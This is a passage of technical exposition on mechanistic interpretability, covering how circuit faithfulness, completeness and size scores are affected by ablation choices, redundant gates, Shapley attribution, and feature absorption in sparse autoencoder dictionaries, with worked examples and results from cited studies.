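Error nodes are treated like any other nodes, so a circuit can include them. In the first version of the paper by Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), the errors accounted for 1–15% of the variance in Pythia-70M's activations. Removing the residual stream's error nodes severely limited the faithfulness that any circuit could reach, while removing those of attention and MLP layers limited it less.

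In the earlier example, a general latent and a subcase latent together write 1.5 units of the general direction, and an error node supplies the balancing −0.5. A circuit that includes both latents but leaves out the error node has a faithfulness of 1.5, assuming a linear target and a baseline of zero. A score above 1 can therefore be a sign of double counting, although it has other causes too.

The scores also leave out the first third of the circuit. Marks and colleagues exclude it because early nodes tend to respond to specific words, and the test prompts use different words from those used to find the circuit. A score computed this way would not test the "short" latent that Chanin and colleagues studied, which is at layer 3 of a 26-layer model.

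### Keeping one latent of an overlapping pair

In the earlier two-latent dictionary with δ = 0.5, each latent sends half of the general signal to a later unit t on "short". Suppose the circuit contains the general latent but not the subcase latent, m is t's output, and ablation sets a latent to zero. These numbers are illustrative.

| How t responds | Faithfulness of the circuit | Same ratio for the rest of the model |
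|---|---|---|
| In proportion to its input | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Switches on above 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Switches on above 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

With the threshold at 0.4, the circuit is perfectly faithful but as incomplete as possible. Adding either the subcase latent or an unrelated latent for commas would leave faithfulness at 1, so faithfulness alone does not show whether a node is redundant or irrelevant. The completeness test separates the two cases, because moving the subcase latent into the circuit lowers the remainder's score from 1 to 0, while moving the comma latent leaves it at 1.

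With the threshold at 0.8, the general latent supplies half of what t needs but gets a faithfulness of 0, the same score as a circuit containing only the comma latent.

The two scores add up to 1 when the response is linear. A total above 1 means that the circuit and the remainder can partly replace each other, and a total below 1 means that they depend on each other. The real circuits of Marks and colleagues seem closer to the second pattern. Their 86-node circuit for agreement across a relative clause had a faithfulness of only 0.21, yet they could eliminate the model's performance by ablating just a few nodes. A total below 1 doesn't require overlap, since nodes in a chain also depend on each other.

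### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) build a general theory from these three kinds of response in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. The receiving node needs all of its inputs in an AND gate, needs only one in an OR gate, and receives a separate contribution from each in an ADDER gate.

Most methods for finding circuits use noising. The researcher runs the model on a normal prompt, replaces one activation with its value from an altered prompt, and keeps the edge if the output changes. This misses OR gates, because when one input is replaced, the other keeps the receiver on. Denoising starts from the altered prompt and restores one normal activation at a time. It finds both inputs of an OR gate but misses AND gates, because restoring one input is not enough to turn the receiver on.

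The search procedure also affects which edges are recovered. When a greedy search with noising discards one edge of an OR gate, it leaves that edge ablated while it tests the other. The second edge is now essential, so the search keeps it. A gradient method finds neither edge because it scores each one with all the others intact.

From these definitions, Chen and colleagues derive the smallest sets of edges that achieve the best possible scores.

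| Gate | Edges needed for faithfulness | Edges needed for completeness |
|---|---|---|
| AND | All | Any one |
| OR | Any one | All |
| ADDER | All | All |

A method that rewards faithfulness and small size will discard all but one edge of every OR gate. If the two inputs are a feature for words that start with S and a feature for the word "short", the circuit may show the model following a general rule or recognising one word, depending on the search order.

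The proposed remedy is to run noising and denoising together and add up the two effects. Comparing the separate results also shows which type of gate each edge belongs to. Edges found only by noising belong to AND gates, edges found only by denoising belong to OR gates, and edges found by both belong to ADDER gates. This works only if the noising and denoising circuits are about the same size. Otherwise, the larger circuit contains ADDER edges that the smaller one lacks, and these look like AND or OR edges.

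Chen and colleagues tested the method in GPT-2 small on three tasks, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing a combined circuit damaged performance more than removing a noising circuit of the same size, so the combined circuits were more complete. They were also more repeatable when the researchers extracted 30 circuits per method with different random seeds and counted the edges on which pairs of circuits disagreed. The table shows how many more disagreements noising produced than the combined method on the task of naming the person who receives an object.

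| Edges in circuit | Greedy search | Gradient estimate | Learned mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 4.7 | 89.6 |
| 5,000 | 127 | 14.5 | 509.5 |

The improvement is only about 2% of the circuit's edges for greedy search in the middle row, but about 9% for learned masks. Faithfulness stayed roughly the same on average, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to show the advantage of a logically complete circuit. ADDER gates contributed the most to the output, which fits Mueller's remark that causes in neural networks usually have additive effects.

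The nodes in these experiments are attention heads and MLPs, and Chen and colleagues mention sparse autoencoders only as a direction for future work. The logic also applies to latents, because it depends on how the receiver responds, not on the type of node sending the signal, but the measured proportions of gates do not. OR gates between heads usually joined heads with the same function, which suggests a real backup, while an OR gate between two overlapping latents may only be a product of the dictionary.

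The scheme also doesn't cover latents that supply unequal shares of the signal. In the earlier example, the general latent supplies 0.7 of the signal, the subcase latent supplies 0.3, and t switches on above 0.5. Noising and denoising both miss the subcase latent in this case, and combining them misses it too.

Experiments with whole components confirm that redundancy can make the choice of edges arbitrary. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models copying a token from earlier in the prompt, and varied how common the tokens were. Edges found for one frequency group also helped on the others, even though the circuits looked specialised for rare or common tokens. In all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The study did not test whether features inside a component specialise,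 so two latents in a shared head could still have different functions.

### What replaces an ablated node

The example above sets ablated latents to zero, Marks and colleagues use averages, and other researchers use values from another prompt. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) showed how much such choices affect the faithfulness score. It re-evaluated a well-known circuit for naming the recipient in GPT-2 small. The circuit's discoverers had found that it recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name. The score could rise above 100% or fall below 0%, depending on the type of ablation, whether it applied to nodes or edges, and whether it covered every token.

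Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. Their example is a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, in which one edge carries only information about token positions. This information is the same for every prompt, so replacing it with a value from another prompt changes nothing and the edge seems unnecessary. Setting it to zero destroys the information and makes the edge essential. Both results are correct because the two ablations define different tasks.

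*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) found the same sensitivity when scoring several circuits for the recipient task with three replacement values: an average, the value from a prompt with different names, and a constant trained to keep the output close to the full model's.

| Circuit | Average | Other prompt | Trained constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand (26 heads) | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
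| Greedy search (402 edges) | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| Gradient estimate (6,498 edges) | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Learned mask (256–268 edges) | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |

The circuit found by hand looks nearly perfect in the first column but is the worst of the four in the second. Scores also depend on how much of a circuit the researcher keeps. Makou and colleagues compared keeping only the edges a method had selected with keeping every outgoing edge of the selected nodes, and found that keeping every outgoing edge raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeated its main experiments with averages in place of zeros to check whether its findings held up.

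Zero is the normal value for a latent. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) points out that ablating a latent to its average instead adds a little of its direction where it doesn't fire, which shifts the score even there.

With overlapping latents, these additions can hide the general feature altogether. Suppose that absorption is complete, every prompt contains an S-word, and 20% of the S-words are "short". The general latent then averages 0.8 and the subcase latent 0.2. After both are ablated to their averages, t still receives

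0.8 + 0.2 = 1,

exactly what it receives in the full model. So m(∅) equals m(M), and faithfulness is zero divided by zero. The researcher needs some prompts with other initial letters before the ratio measures anything.

Replacing a latent's value with its value from another prompt can create an effect that neither prompt has. At δ = 0.5, t receives 1 for both "short" and "snake". But if the researcher keeps the general latent at its value for "short" and sets the subcase latent to its value for "snake", which is zero, t receives only 0.5. A unit with a threshold of 0.8 then turns off, although it is on for both words.

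### What an average hides

Suppose again that absorption is complete and that "short" makes up 20% of the S-words. A circuit containing only the general latent reproduces t's input on every other S-word and none of it on "short". With a baseline of zero, its average faithfulness is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

A circuit that supplied 80% of the signal on every prompt would also score 0.8. The average does not distinguish this circuit, which is slightly weak everywhere, from the first, which completely fails to explain an exception.

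Mean ablation widens the gap between ordinary S-words and "short" without changing the average ratio. If half of the prompts contain S-words and the researcher scores the circuit on those prompts, the ratio is 1.2 for ordinary S-words and −0.8 for "short", and the average is still 0.8.

A faithfulness cut-off can then accept a circuit with a hidden exception. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) looked for the circuits that four models use to distinguish living agents from inanimate causes, and selected the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 85%. The circuit in the example falls below that threshold. If "short" made up 10% of the S-words instead of 20%, the circuit would score 0.9 and pass, but it would still fail on every prompt with "short".

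Node selection can remove the exception even earlier. Marks and colleagues average each node's effect over all prompts before comparing it with a threshold, which was 0.1 for their 86-node circuit. A subcase latent with an effect of 0.4 on a fifth of the prompts and no effect on the rest would average 0.08 and be dropped, even though it matters more on those prompts than many of the nodes that stay.

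The score also depends on whether researchers average before or after taking the ratio. Marks and colleagues average the metric first and then take the ratio, whereas Punzo and colleagues compute a ratio for each pair of prompts and average the ratios. Suppose the full model scores the right answer above the wrong one by 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, the circuit does so by 2 and 0.3, and the baseline difference is zero on both. Averaging first gives 2.3/4.1, or 0.56. Averaging the ratios gives (0.5 + 3)/2, or 1.75, because the second prompt's small denominator inflates its ratio. In the recipient task, Miller and colleagues found individual prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. They recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

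A high faithfulness score can hide a circuit's failure to reproduce the model's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues checked how often circuits give the same answer as the model, separating prompts the model gets right from those it gets wrong. Under mean ablation, the recipient circuit found by hand, whose faithfulness was 0.956, matched 99.5% of the model's right answers but only 15.2% of its wrong ones. Errors are so rare in this task (225 of 26,000 prompts in one test set) that they barely affect an average. When Zhang and colleagues added 63 combinations of attention heads and token positions, the circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors in that set instead of 14.2%, and its agreement on correct answers fell by less than half a percentage point.

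These circuits consist of attention heads, so absorption did not cause the missing errors. But the same procedure would also work for absorption. A researcher could report faithfulness separately for prompts where the general latent fires and prompts where a probe detects the general feature but the latent does not fire.

### Counting nodes

Size is the third common score, and researchers usually prefer the smallest circuit that reaches a given faithfulness. Marks and colleagues found that about 100 nodes explained most of the performance in Pythia-70M and about 500 did so in Gemma-2-2B. When they used neurons as nodes, explaining half of the performance took about 1,500 neurons in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma. They caution that error nodes are not comparable with neurons, because each error node can carry a whole vector of unexplained activity.

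A circuit's node count depends on the dictionary as well as the model. Suppose several latents share one general feature equally and all fire on the same prompt. The table shows how many of them a circuit needs to reach 85% faithfulness, with a baseline of zero.

| Latents sharing the feature | Linear response | Switches on above 0.4 | Switches on above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
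| 6 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| 10 | 9 | 5 | 9 |

The model does the same thing in every row. A researcher who compared circuit sizes across two dictionaries could conclude that one behaviour is nine times as complex as another when the dictionaries differ only in how finely they divide the feature.

Clean splitting has a similar effect over a set of prompts. If six latents divide the inputs between them, only one fires at a time, but a circuit that covers the whole set needs all six. The count can also be too small. Under full absorption, the circuit with only the general latent leaves out the exception, so it has one node fewer than a correct account and looks simpler.

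Redundancy may be worst among the most important latents. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) examined hundreds of sparse autoencoders and found that the latents with the largest share of total activation tended to be harder to interpret and more redundant. Its redundancy test looks for pairs of latents with nearly identical decoder directions, so it would miss absorption. Even with δ = 1, the cosine similarity between the two decoder vectors in the example is only about 0.71.

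Grouping nodes by role gives a better idea of how many steps a circuit has. Marks and colleagues summarise their 86 nodes in a diagram with a few groups, such as latents that detect whether the subject is singular or plural. Each group's shading shows the sum of its nodes' estimated effects, which raises the question of whether these effects can be added.

### Sharing the credit

Adding up the effects of separate ablations gives the right total for ADDER gates, but it misses the effect of OR gates and counts the effect of AND gates twice. The Shapley value, which appeared earlier as the average of the effects of removing and injecting a latent, avoids both errors. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a contributor's share in general as the average amount it adds to every possible set of the others, with each set size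 given the same total weight. The shares always add up to the total effect.

This makes Shapley values better for dividing credit among overlapping latents, but they don't detect redundancy. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves this for two AI models with identical responses. Either could replace the other completely, yet each gets a share of one half. *InstaSHAP* (2025) explains that this happens because Shapley values divide each interaction equally among its members, whether they duplicate each other or need each other.

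The interaction, I, distinguishes the cases. For two latents, it is the sum of the single ablation effects minus the joint effect. The table shows I for δ = 0.5.

| How t responds | Shapley share of each latent | Interaction I | Variation that separate effects can't explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to its input | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Switches on above 0.4 | 0.5 | −1 | 1/3 |
| Switches on above 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 1/3 |

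A negative interaction indicates that the latents can replace each other, and a positive one that they depend on each other. The last column uses a measure from *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026). It is the share of the variation across all combinations of present and absent latents that the best-fitting sum of their separate effects does not explain.

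Ma and colleagues estimated this share for the 16 most active latents on each prompt, using 384 of the 65,536 possible combinations, chosen at random. The remainder was small in many settings. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the median was about 2%, compared with 12% when they randomly rotated the latents' contributions within the same space. Adding a term for each pair of latents improved the ranking of new combinations in all 18 settings.

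That result is encouraging for sums of fitted effects, but it does not justify adding up single-ablation effects. A fitted effect averages over many combinations of other latents, whereas a single ablation measures a latent's effect only when all the others are present. In an OR gate, each latent has a fitted effect of 0.5 and a single-ablation effect of 0. The main tests also used late layers, which leave less of the model to create interactions, and the remainder was larger at earlier layers in eight of nine comparisons. When Ma and colleagues added 16 steering directions to Llama-3.1-8B instead of removing latents that were already active, separate effects did not predict about 64% of the variation. They chose latents by activation, not meaning, so they give no figure for overlapping pairs.

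Computing exact Shapley values is practical only for a few contributors, because the number of combinations doubles with each added contributor. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses them for the three inputs of an attention head (query, key and value), which have only eight combinations. Integrated gradients, which Marks and colleagues use to estimate node effects, divide credit with less computation. The method moves activations from their normal to their replacement values in ten steps and adds up the gradients along the way. If all the latents in a dictionary move together, their scores add up to the joint effect, apart from the error of using so few steps. In the example, the shares are then 1 − δ and δ for any smooth response. If each latent moves alone, the method only approximates the effect of ablating that latent by itself and, like single ablation, misses OR gates.

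These two ways of sharing credit can disagree. When the two latents supply 0.7 and 0.3 of the signal and t switches on above 0.5, the Shapley shares are 1 and 0, because the first latent alone determines whether t switches on. Moving the latents together along a smooth version of the threshold gives 0.7 and 0.3, which match how much of the signal each latent supplies.

Some variants of the Shapley value account for dependence between contributors, but they don't solve the problem of dividing credit between overlapping latents. One variant adds causes before their effects. If a researcher put the general latent first, it would get all the credit in an OR gate and none in an AND gate. Sun and colleagues object that this ordering denies the earlier variable any credit for working with the later one. The ordering is also hard to justify here, since starting with S doesn't cause a word to be "short".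 *MinShap* (2026) is designed for redundant features and assumes that a latent which adds nothing to a small set adds nothing to a larger one. It considers this assumption natural for sparse autoencoders, whose latents behave roughly additively. An AND gate between two overlapping latents violates the assumption, because each latent adds nothing alone but produces the full effect once the other is present.

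A study of real latents also found that shared-credit scores can predict causal effects poorly. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, computed Shapley-based scores for latents in GPT-2 small on film reviews and compared them with the effects of changing the latents. Across 116 latents, score size correlated only weakly with effect size (0.26 to 0.28), and the sign of the score did not reliably predict the direction of the effect. Some of the mismatch may arise because the scores came from a separate classifier trained on the latents, while the effects came from the language model itself. Averaging the scores over all sentences made them worse at predicting direction. Among latents active on a given sentence, the scores for that sentence had a slight positive correlation with the signed effects, while the averaged scores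 had a negative one.

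## Exceptions that absorption leaves in circuit explanations

Absorption can make a circuit explanation false for particular words, even if the model handles those words in the same way as the others. Suppose a researcher draws attribution graphs for a hundred words that begin with S and finds the same latent in nearly all of them, with a strong edge to the answer. The latent appears to supply the information that a word starts with S, but it may not do so for every word.

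### A letter latent that misses one word

The "short" example comes from a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 16,000 latents for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. On an average token, 59 of these latents are active. Chanin and colleagues found that latent 6510 had the encoder vector that best matched a probe for an initial S. Its F1 score for detecting S-words is 0.81. F1 combines precision (the share of the latent's activations that fall on S-words) with recall (the share of S-words on which it fires). Perfect precision and a recall of 68% would give this score, so the latent could be missing almost a third of S-words.

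In a prompt with several S-words, latent 6510 fired on all of them except "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short" such as "SHORT", fired on that word instead. The model could still spell the word, and the probe still detected the S. Latent 1085 aligns only weakly with the probe direction, but it fires strongly enough to contribute about as much along that direction as latent 6510 usually does.

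Ablating latent 1085 on "short" reduced the correct letter's lead over the average of the other letters by more than 6 logits, while no other latent came close to 0.5. The effect came from the first-letter direction, since it disappeared when Chanin and colleagues removed that direction from the latent. Because the experiment ablated latents one at a time, it doesn't rule out a weaker contribution from the word's identity, spread over many other latents or the reconstruction error.

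They also tried to change the model's answer by setting the main latent for the true first letter to zero and raising the one for a random other letter to its usual strength. With the best dictionaries, in layers 7 to 9, this substantially replaced the original letter with the new one on average, but the answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption would produce such differences, since setting latent 6510 to zero removes nothing from a word on which it is already off. They did not check whether the unaffected words were the absorbed ones.

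### Measuring the absorption rate

To find out how common such exceptions are, Chanin and colleagues defined an absorption rate for each dictionary:

1. Find the main latents for each letter. Start with the best single latent, and add another if it raises the F1 score of a probe that reads only these latents by more than 0.03. This treats a clean split, such as separate latents for "l" and "L", as one detector.
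2. Collect the words on which none of the main latents fires, although a probe on the model's activations identifies the letter correctly.
3. Estimate the effect of ablating each latent on these words, using a random 200 words if a letter has more.
4. Count a word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect leads the next by at least 1.0 and has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe direction.
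5. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number that the probe identifies correctly.

Absorption appeared in every dictionary tested, including some for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate varied widely between letters and was higher in wider dictionaries and in sparser ones, which activate fewer latents per token. This creates a tradeoff for circuit research, because a sparser dictionary gives a smaller graph but more exceptions. The main latents in sparse dictionaries also tended to have high precision and low recall, so a reader can trust the presence of a node more than its absence.

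The measured absorption rate is probably too low. The metric misses words on which the main latent fires weakly. It also misses words on which several latents share the letter direction, because no single latent then leads by 1.0. The metric stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then, attention has moved the letter information from the word to the position where the model answers, so ablating latents at the word has little effect.

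Karvonen and colleagues changed the measure to address all three problems. They replaced ablation with the amount of the probe direction that each latent writes. If the main latents contribute less of that direction than the model's activation contains, the word's score is

A / (A + M)

where M is the contribution of the main latents and A is that of the absorbing latents. Otherwise the score is zero. The table compares the two measures on invented cases, each with 1 unit of the letter direction in the activation.

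| What writes the letter direction on one word | Ablation measure | Projection measure |
|---|---|---|
| One subcase latent writes all of it | 1 | 1 |
| Two subcase latents write half each | 0 | 1 |
| The general latent and a subcase latent write half each | 0 | 0.5 |
| The general latent writes 0.9; unrelated latents add 0.2 and subtract 0.1 | 0 | 0.18 |

The last row shows a drawback of the change. With the published settings, every other latent that contributes positively, however slightly, counts as absorbing, and negative contributions don't count. Small accidental alignments can therefore produce a score above zero. The new measure also doesn't test whether the model uses what the absorbing latents write. It seems better suited to comparing dictionaries than to deciding whether a particular word is an exception.

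The two measures agree on how width and sparsity affect absorption. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 dictionaries and found that absorption worsened as width grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, though only slightly for one hierarchical design. They also found that it lessened when more latents were active per token. These trends are fairly secure because the two measures have different weaknesses.

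A subcase can also cover more than one word. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* treats two-letter prefixes such as "st" as subcases of a letter, and reports one example in which absorption affects 35% of the letter's tokens. It also finds that labels and activations are enough to measure absorption without a probe, which would help when a good probe is hard to train.

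Most of the evidence still concerns spelling, where correct labels are easy to obtain. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the first-letter benchmark to families of related concepts. *HiPACE*, which defines absorption in almost the opposite way, uses families from WordNet, a database of word meanings. As a control, it repeats the evaluation on randomly assembled groups of siblings to check that the result depends on a real hierarchy.

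### One mechanism that looks like two

Latent 1085 ("short") affects the answer through the same kind of first-letter direction that latent 6510 ("starts with S") writes. But if the graph for "snake" runs through latent 6510 and the graph for "short" runs through latent 1085, a reader may think the model applies a rule to "snake" and has memorised "short" as an exception.

Collecting more prompts does not correct the mistake. Suppose the general latent fires on 80 out of 100 S-words, and each of the other 20 has its own absorbing latent. If the researcher keeps only nodes that appear in at least half of the graphs, the general latent alone remains, and the model seems to follow a rule with 20 exceptions. Raising the threshold to 85% removes every node, so there seems to be no common mechanism. Yet the model could be using one direction on all 100 words. The general latent in a second dictionary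 might miss a different 20 words, which would change the list of exceptions even though the model is the same.

(An average faithfulness score has the opposite fault, since it can hide exceptions that a comparison of graphs would reveal.)

Exceptions can also be gradual. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) describes a "soft" form of absorption, in which both latents fire but the parent tends to be weaker when the child is stronger. The two-latent construction predicts this. If the subcase is present at strength c, the general latent fires at

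1 − δc.

At δ = 0.5, this is 0.75 for c = 0.5, 0.5 for c = 1, and zero for c = 2. The general latent is therefore most likely to fall below the pruning cut-off on the clearest examples of the subcase. Only the proportions within the dictionary have changed on those prompts, but a reader might think the model has changed its strategy.

### Nodes that are missing because they are off

An attribution graph contains only active latents. On "short", latent 6510 is therefore absent from the graph, along with millions of irrelevant latents in a large dictionary, and nothing in the graph shows that latent 6510 should have fired.

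Ameisen and colleagues had the same problem with real inhibition. To explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan, they needed the "can't answer" latents that knowledge of Jordan had switched off. They found these latents by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin, and looking at latents active on at least one of the two. For spelling, a researcher could compare "short" with "snake" and add the "starts with S" latent to the graph for "short", even though that latent is off on "short".

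The inputs to the added node would then be informative. In the two-latent construction with full absorption, the general latent's total input is the amount of f₁ minus the amount of f₂:

| Word | From the first letter | From the word "short" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| snake | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| short | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| table | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The latent is off for both "short" and "table", but only "short" gives it two large inputs that cancel. This pattern makes the latent a candidate for absorption but doesn't prove it, because real inhibition of the general feature would also produce a positive and a negative input.

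The comparison works only if the researcher already suspects a particular latent or chooses a suitable second prompt. As a more automatic method, Ameisen and colleagues suggest listing inactive latents that are "one ablation away" from being active. In TopK dictionaries, this list may be too long to be useful. Li found that reducing one latent's activation by just a tenth changed which latents were active in the next layer in 19% to 25% of cases. Many latents are just below the cutoff for reasons unrelated to absorption, so a researcher would need to filter the list, for example by keeping only latents whose decoder directions match a probe for the feature.

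### Exceptions in the dictionary and exceptions in the model

Sometimes a missing node is correct. A model might really have memorised the spelling of one word, and in that case a graph that treats the word separately describes it accurately. To tell the two situations apart, a researcher has to intervene on the model's own activation, because the dictionary's account is the thing in doubt. One possible test has three steps:

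1. Train a probe for an initial S at the layer and token where the general latent failed to fire. Leave "short" and its variants out of the training words, then check whether the probe detects the S in "short".
2. Remove the probe direction from the model's full activation, both on "short" and on S-words where the general latent does fire.
3. Compare how much of the model's preference for S remains.

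The next table gives illustrative results for a later unit t that promotes the answer S. On "snake", t receives 1 normally and 0 after the removal. The last column shows how much the model itself treats "short" differently.

| How the model handles "short" | Normal input to t | Input left after removal |
|---|---|---|
| It uses the S direction, as it does for "snake" | 1 | 0 |
| It uses the S direction and also a memorised answer | 1.4 | 0.4 |
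| It uses only a memorised answer | 1 | 1 |

The general latent could be off in all three rows. The exception comes entirely from the dictionary in the first row and from the model in the last. In the middle row it comes from both, but a researcher who looked only at the size of the drop would miss this, because the input falls by 1, just as it does for "snake".

The probe alone cannot settle the question, since it may detect information that the model never uses. If the probe doesn't detect the S in "short", the model may still compute the letter at a later layer or represent it in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

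Chanin and colleagues carried out much of this test for "short", but they removed the probe direction only from latent 1085, not from the whole activation, and did not report a matching removal for words on which latent 6510 fires. Their result makes the first row by far the most likely for this word. The absorption rate is based on part of the same reasoning and covers many words, but it only requires the absorbing latent to be somewhat similar to the probe direction. It doesn't test whether the latent's effect disappears when that direction is removed, so a few of the words it counts could be real cases of memorisation.

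Redrawing the graph with another dictionary takes less work. If "short" now activates the general latent, the earlier exception came from the dictionary. If the exception persists, the result is weak evidence, because the same training pressure could make both dictionaries absorb the same common words. Dictionaries also differ for other reasons. When Li transferred attribution graphs between dictionaries trained from different random seeds, much of each graph disappeared, and the lost part involved latents just below the cutoff.

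### Twelve prompts completed with "during"

The spelling experiments start from a known feature of the input. Ameisen and colleagues started from an output instead. They looked for a "say 'during'" latent in Claude 3.5 Haiku and found none that fired on all twelve of their prompts.

This test is demanding because a latent fails it by missing a single prompt. If a latent has 95% recall and its misses are independent, the chance that it fires on all twelve prompts is 0.95¹², or 54%. At 90% recall, the chance is 28%. A dictionary could therefore contain a fairly good "say 'during'" latent and still fail. Latents also became more specific as the dictionary grew, which is better evidence of a systematic problem.

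The problem here is less clear. Ameisen and colleagues present the result as splitting, and suggest that the latents may represent different contexts that call for the word "during". Some of the gaps could also come from absorption, or the model might have several separate ways of reaching the same word. The probe test would be harder to apply because any mechanism that produces "during" must eventually raise that word's score. All twelve prompts will therefore share a direction near the output, even if everything before it differs. A researcher would have to look for a shared direction in earlier layers and show that removing it affects all twelve answers.

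Grouping related latents by hand helps with individual graphs, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that grouping makes it hard to study whether a mechanism generalises, because different members of a group may be active on different prompts.

### How often circuits share nodes across prompts

If exceptions and splits are common, circuits for different examples of one task should share few latents. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measured this overlap for six tasks, including two-digit addition, true-or-false logic and science questions, in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, it scored every node with a gradient-based method and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit. A task's shared circuit is the set of nodes that appear in at least half of these individual circuits. Reuse is the average fraction of an individual circuit that belongs to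 the shared one.

Median reuse was 88.6% when the nodes were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, but 3.9% when they were individual MLP neurons, using the same scoring method. A second scoring method gave 78.4% and 4.5%, so the contrast holds under both.

The high figure is less impressive than it looks. Gemma-2-2B has 234 heads and MLP blocks, and each circuit contains 24 of them. In the addition task, an average of 23.7 of those 24 were MLP blocks, and the model has only 26 MLP blocks in total. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 share at least 22, or 92%, regardless of what the model computes. Component circuits were also barely specific to their tasks. Under the main scoring method, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuits of other tasks, compared with 29.4 points for neuron circuits.

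The study repeated the analysis for Gemma-2-2B with latents from Gemma Scope, using one dictionary of about 16,000 latents for each of the 26 layers. Average reuse was 17.3%, against 9.4% for the same model's neurons and at least 91% on every task for its components. Much of the advantage over neurons came from addition:

| Task | Reuse of latents |
|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 41% |
| Picking an object's colour from a list of choices | 29% |
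| Naming the person who receives an object | 22% |
| True-or-false logic and two sets of science questions | 2–5% |

For addition, neurons reached only 4%. Without that task, the averages would be about 13% for latents and 10% for neurons. When a latent had to appear in 75% of the individual circuits instead of half, reuse fell to 8.4% or less on every task. Latents did give much smaller shared circuits, averaging 226 nodes compared with 2,242 for neurons, and ablating either kind did similar damage.

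### Other reasons for low reuse

The study lists absorption and splitting as possible confounds for these low figures. However, neurons also show low reuse across examples, and absorption cannot explain that because neurons do not come from a learned dictionary. Whatever causes the low reuse of neurons may affect latents too.

The effect of dictionary size is also evidence against overlap as the main cause. Absorption and splitting both tend to increase with width, so if overlap were the main cause, reuse should fall in a wider dictionary. With about 65,000 latents per layer instead of 16,000, reuse stayed the same on two tasks and fell slightly on addition. However, this control covered only the three tasks with the highest reuse, not those where reuse was already close to zero.

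Some variation between examples' circuits is correct. In the task of naming a recipient, ablating the 256 latents that the examples shared left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each example's own top latents instead lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats, making it at least 160,000 times less likely. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* concludes that the shared latents represent the sentence template, while the latents that select the name differ between examples. Because the names differ, a circuit that used the same name latents for every example would be wrong.

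The choice of scoring method also affects which components a circuit includes. Circuits that the two methods found for the same task shared only 23% of their combined components, while circuits that the main method found for two different tasks shared 56%. A small difference in score can therefore move a latent close to the 10% cut-off into or out of a circuit, even if its role in the model is the same.

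Latents can also switch off when the context changes slightly. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, compared sentences such as "This is a shovel" with versions that put one to five adjectives before the noun. Typically 20% to 60% of the latents active on the noun switched off, and the share rose with the number of adjectives, although a yellow shovel is still a shovel and these latents should mostly stay on.

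This looks like absorption, because "yellow shovel" implies "shovel" and a more specific latent could fire in place of the general one. Bolik and colleagues consider that explanation incomplete because dictionaries designed to reduce absorption showed broadly similar losses. The comparison is not decisive, because *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* found that dictionaries of the same type remain prone to the soft form, and a latent that weakens enough can still fall below its activation threshold.

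Bolik and colleagues also looked at the encoder's output before the activation function. Among lost latents that had been active in earlier layers, about 80% had a value near zero at the noun, and few had a clearly negative one. They interpret this as the latents losing their input rather than being suppressed. However, full absorption in the two-latent construction also gives a value of zero, because the general feature contributes 1 and the subcase contributes −1. Since missing inputs and cancelling inputs give the same total, a researcher would need to examine the inputs separately to tell which occurred.

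First-letter spelling would be a better task for estimating how much of the low reuse comes from overlap, because a probe can identify the general feature and the correct answer depends on it for every word. A researcher could measure how often S-words share latents, then use the removal test to find the words for which the model uses the same S direction. If some of those words don't share a first-letter latent, the cause would be the dictionary or the scoring method rather than the model. No published study appears to have made this comparison.

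## Grouping latents and training hierarchical dictionaries as repairs

When a graph splits one first-letter signal between a "starts with S" latent and a "short" latent, a researcher can treat the two latents as one node or train a dictionary that doesn't split the signal. Grouping changes the circuit directly, but someone has to choose the right latents to group. New training methods reduce absorption, but their main evaluations test the dictionaries, not the circuits built from them.

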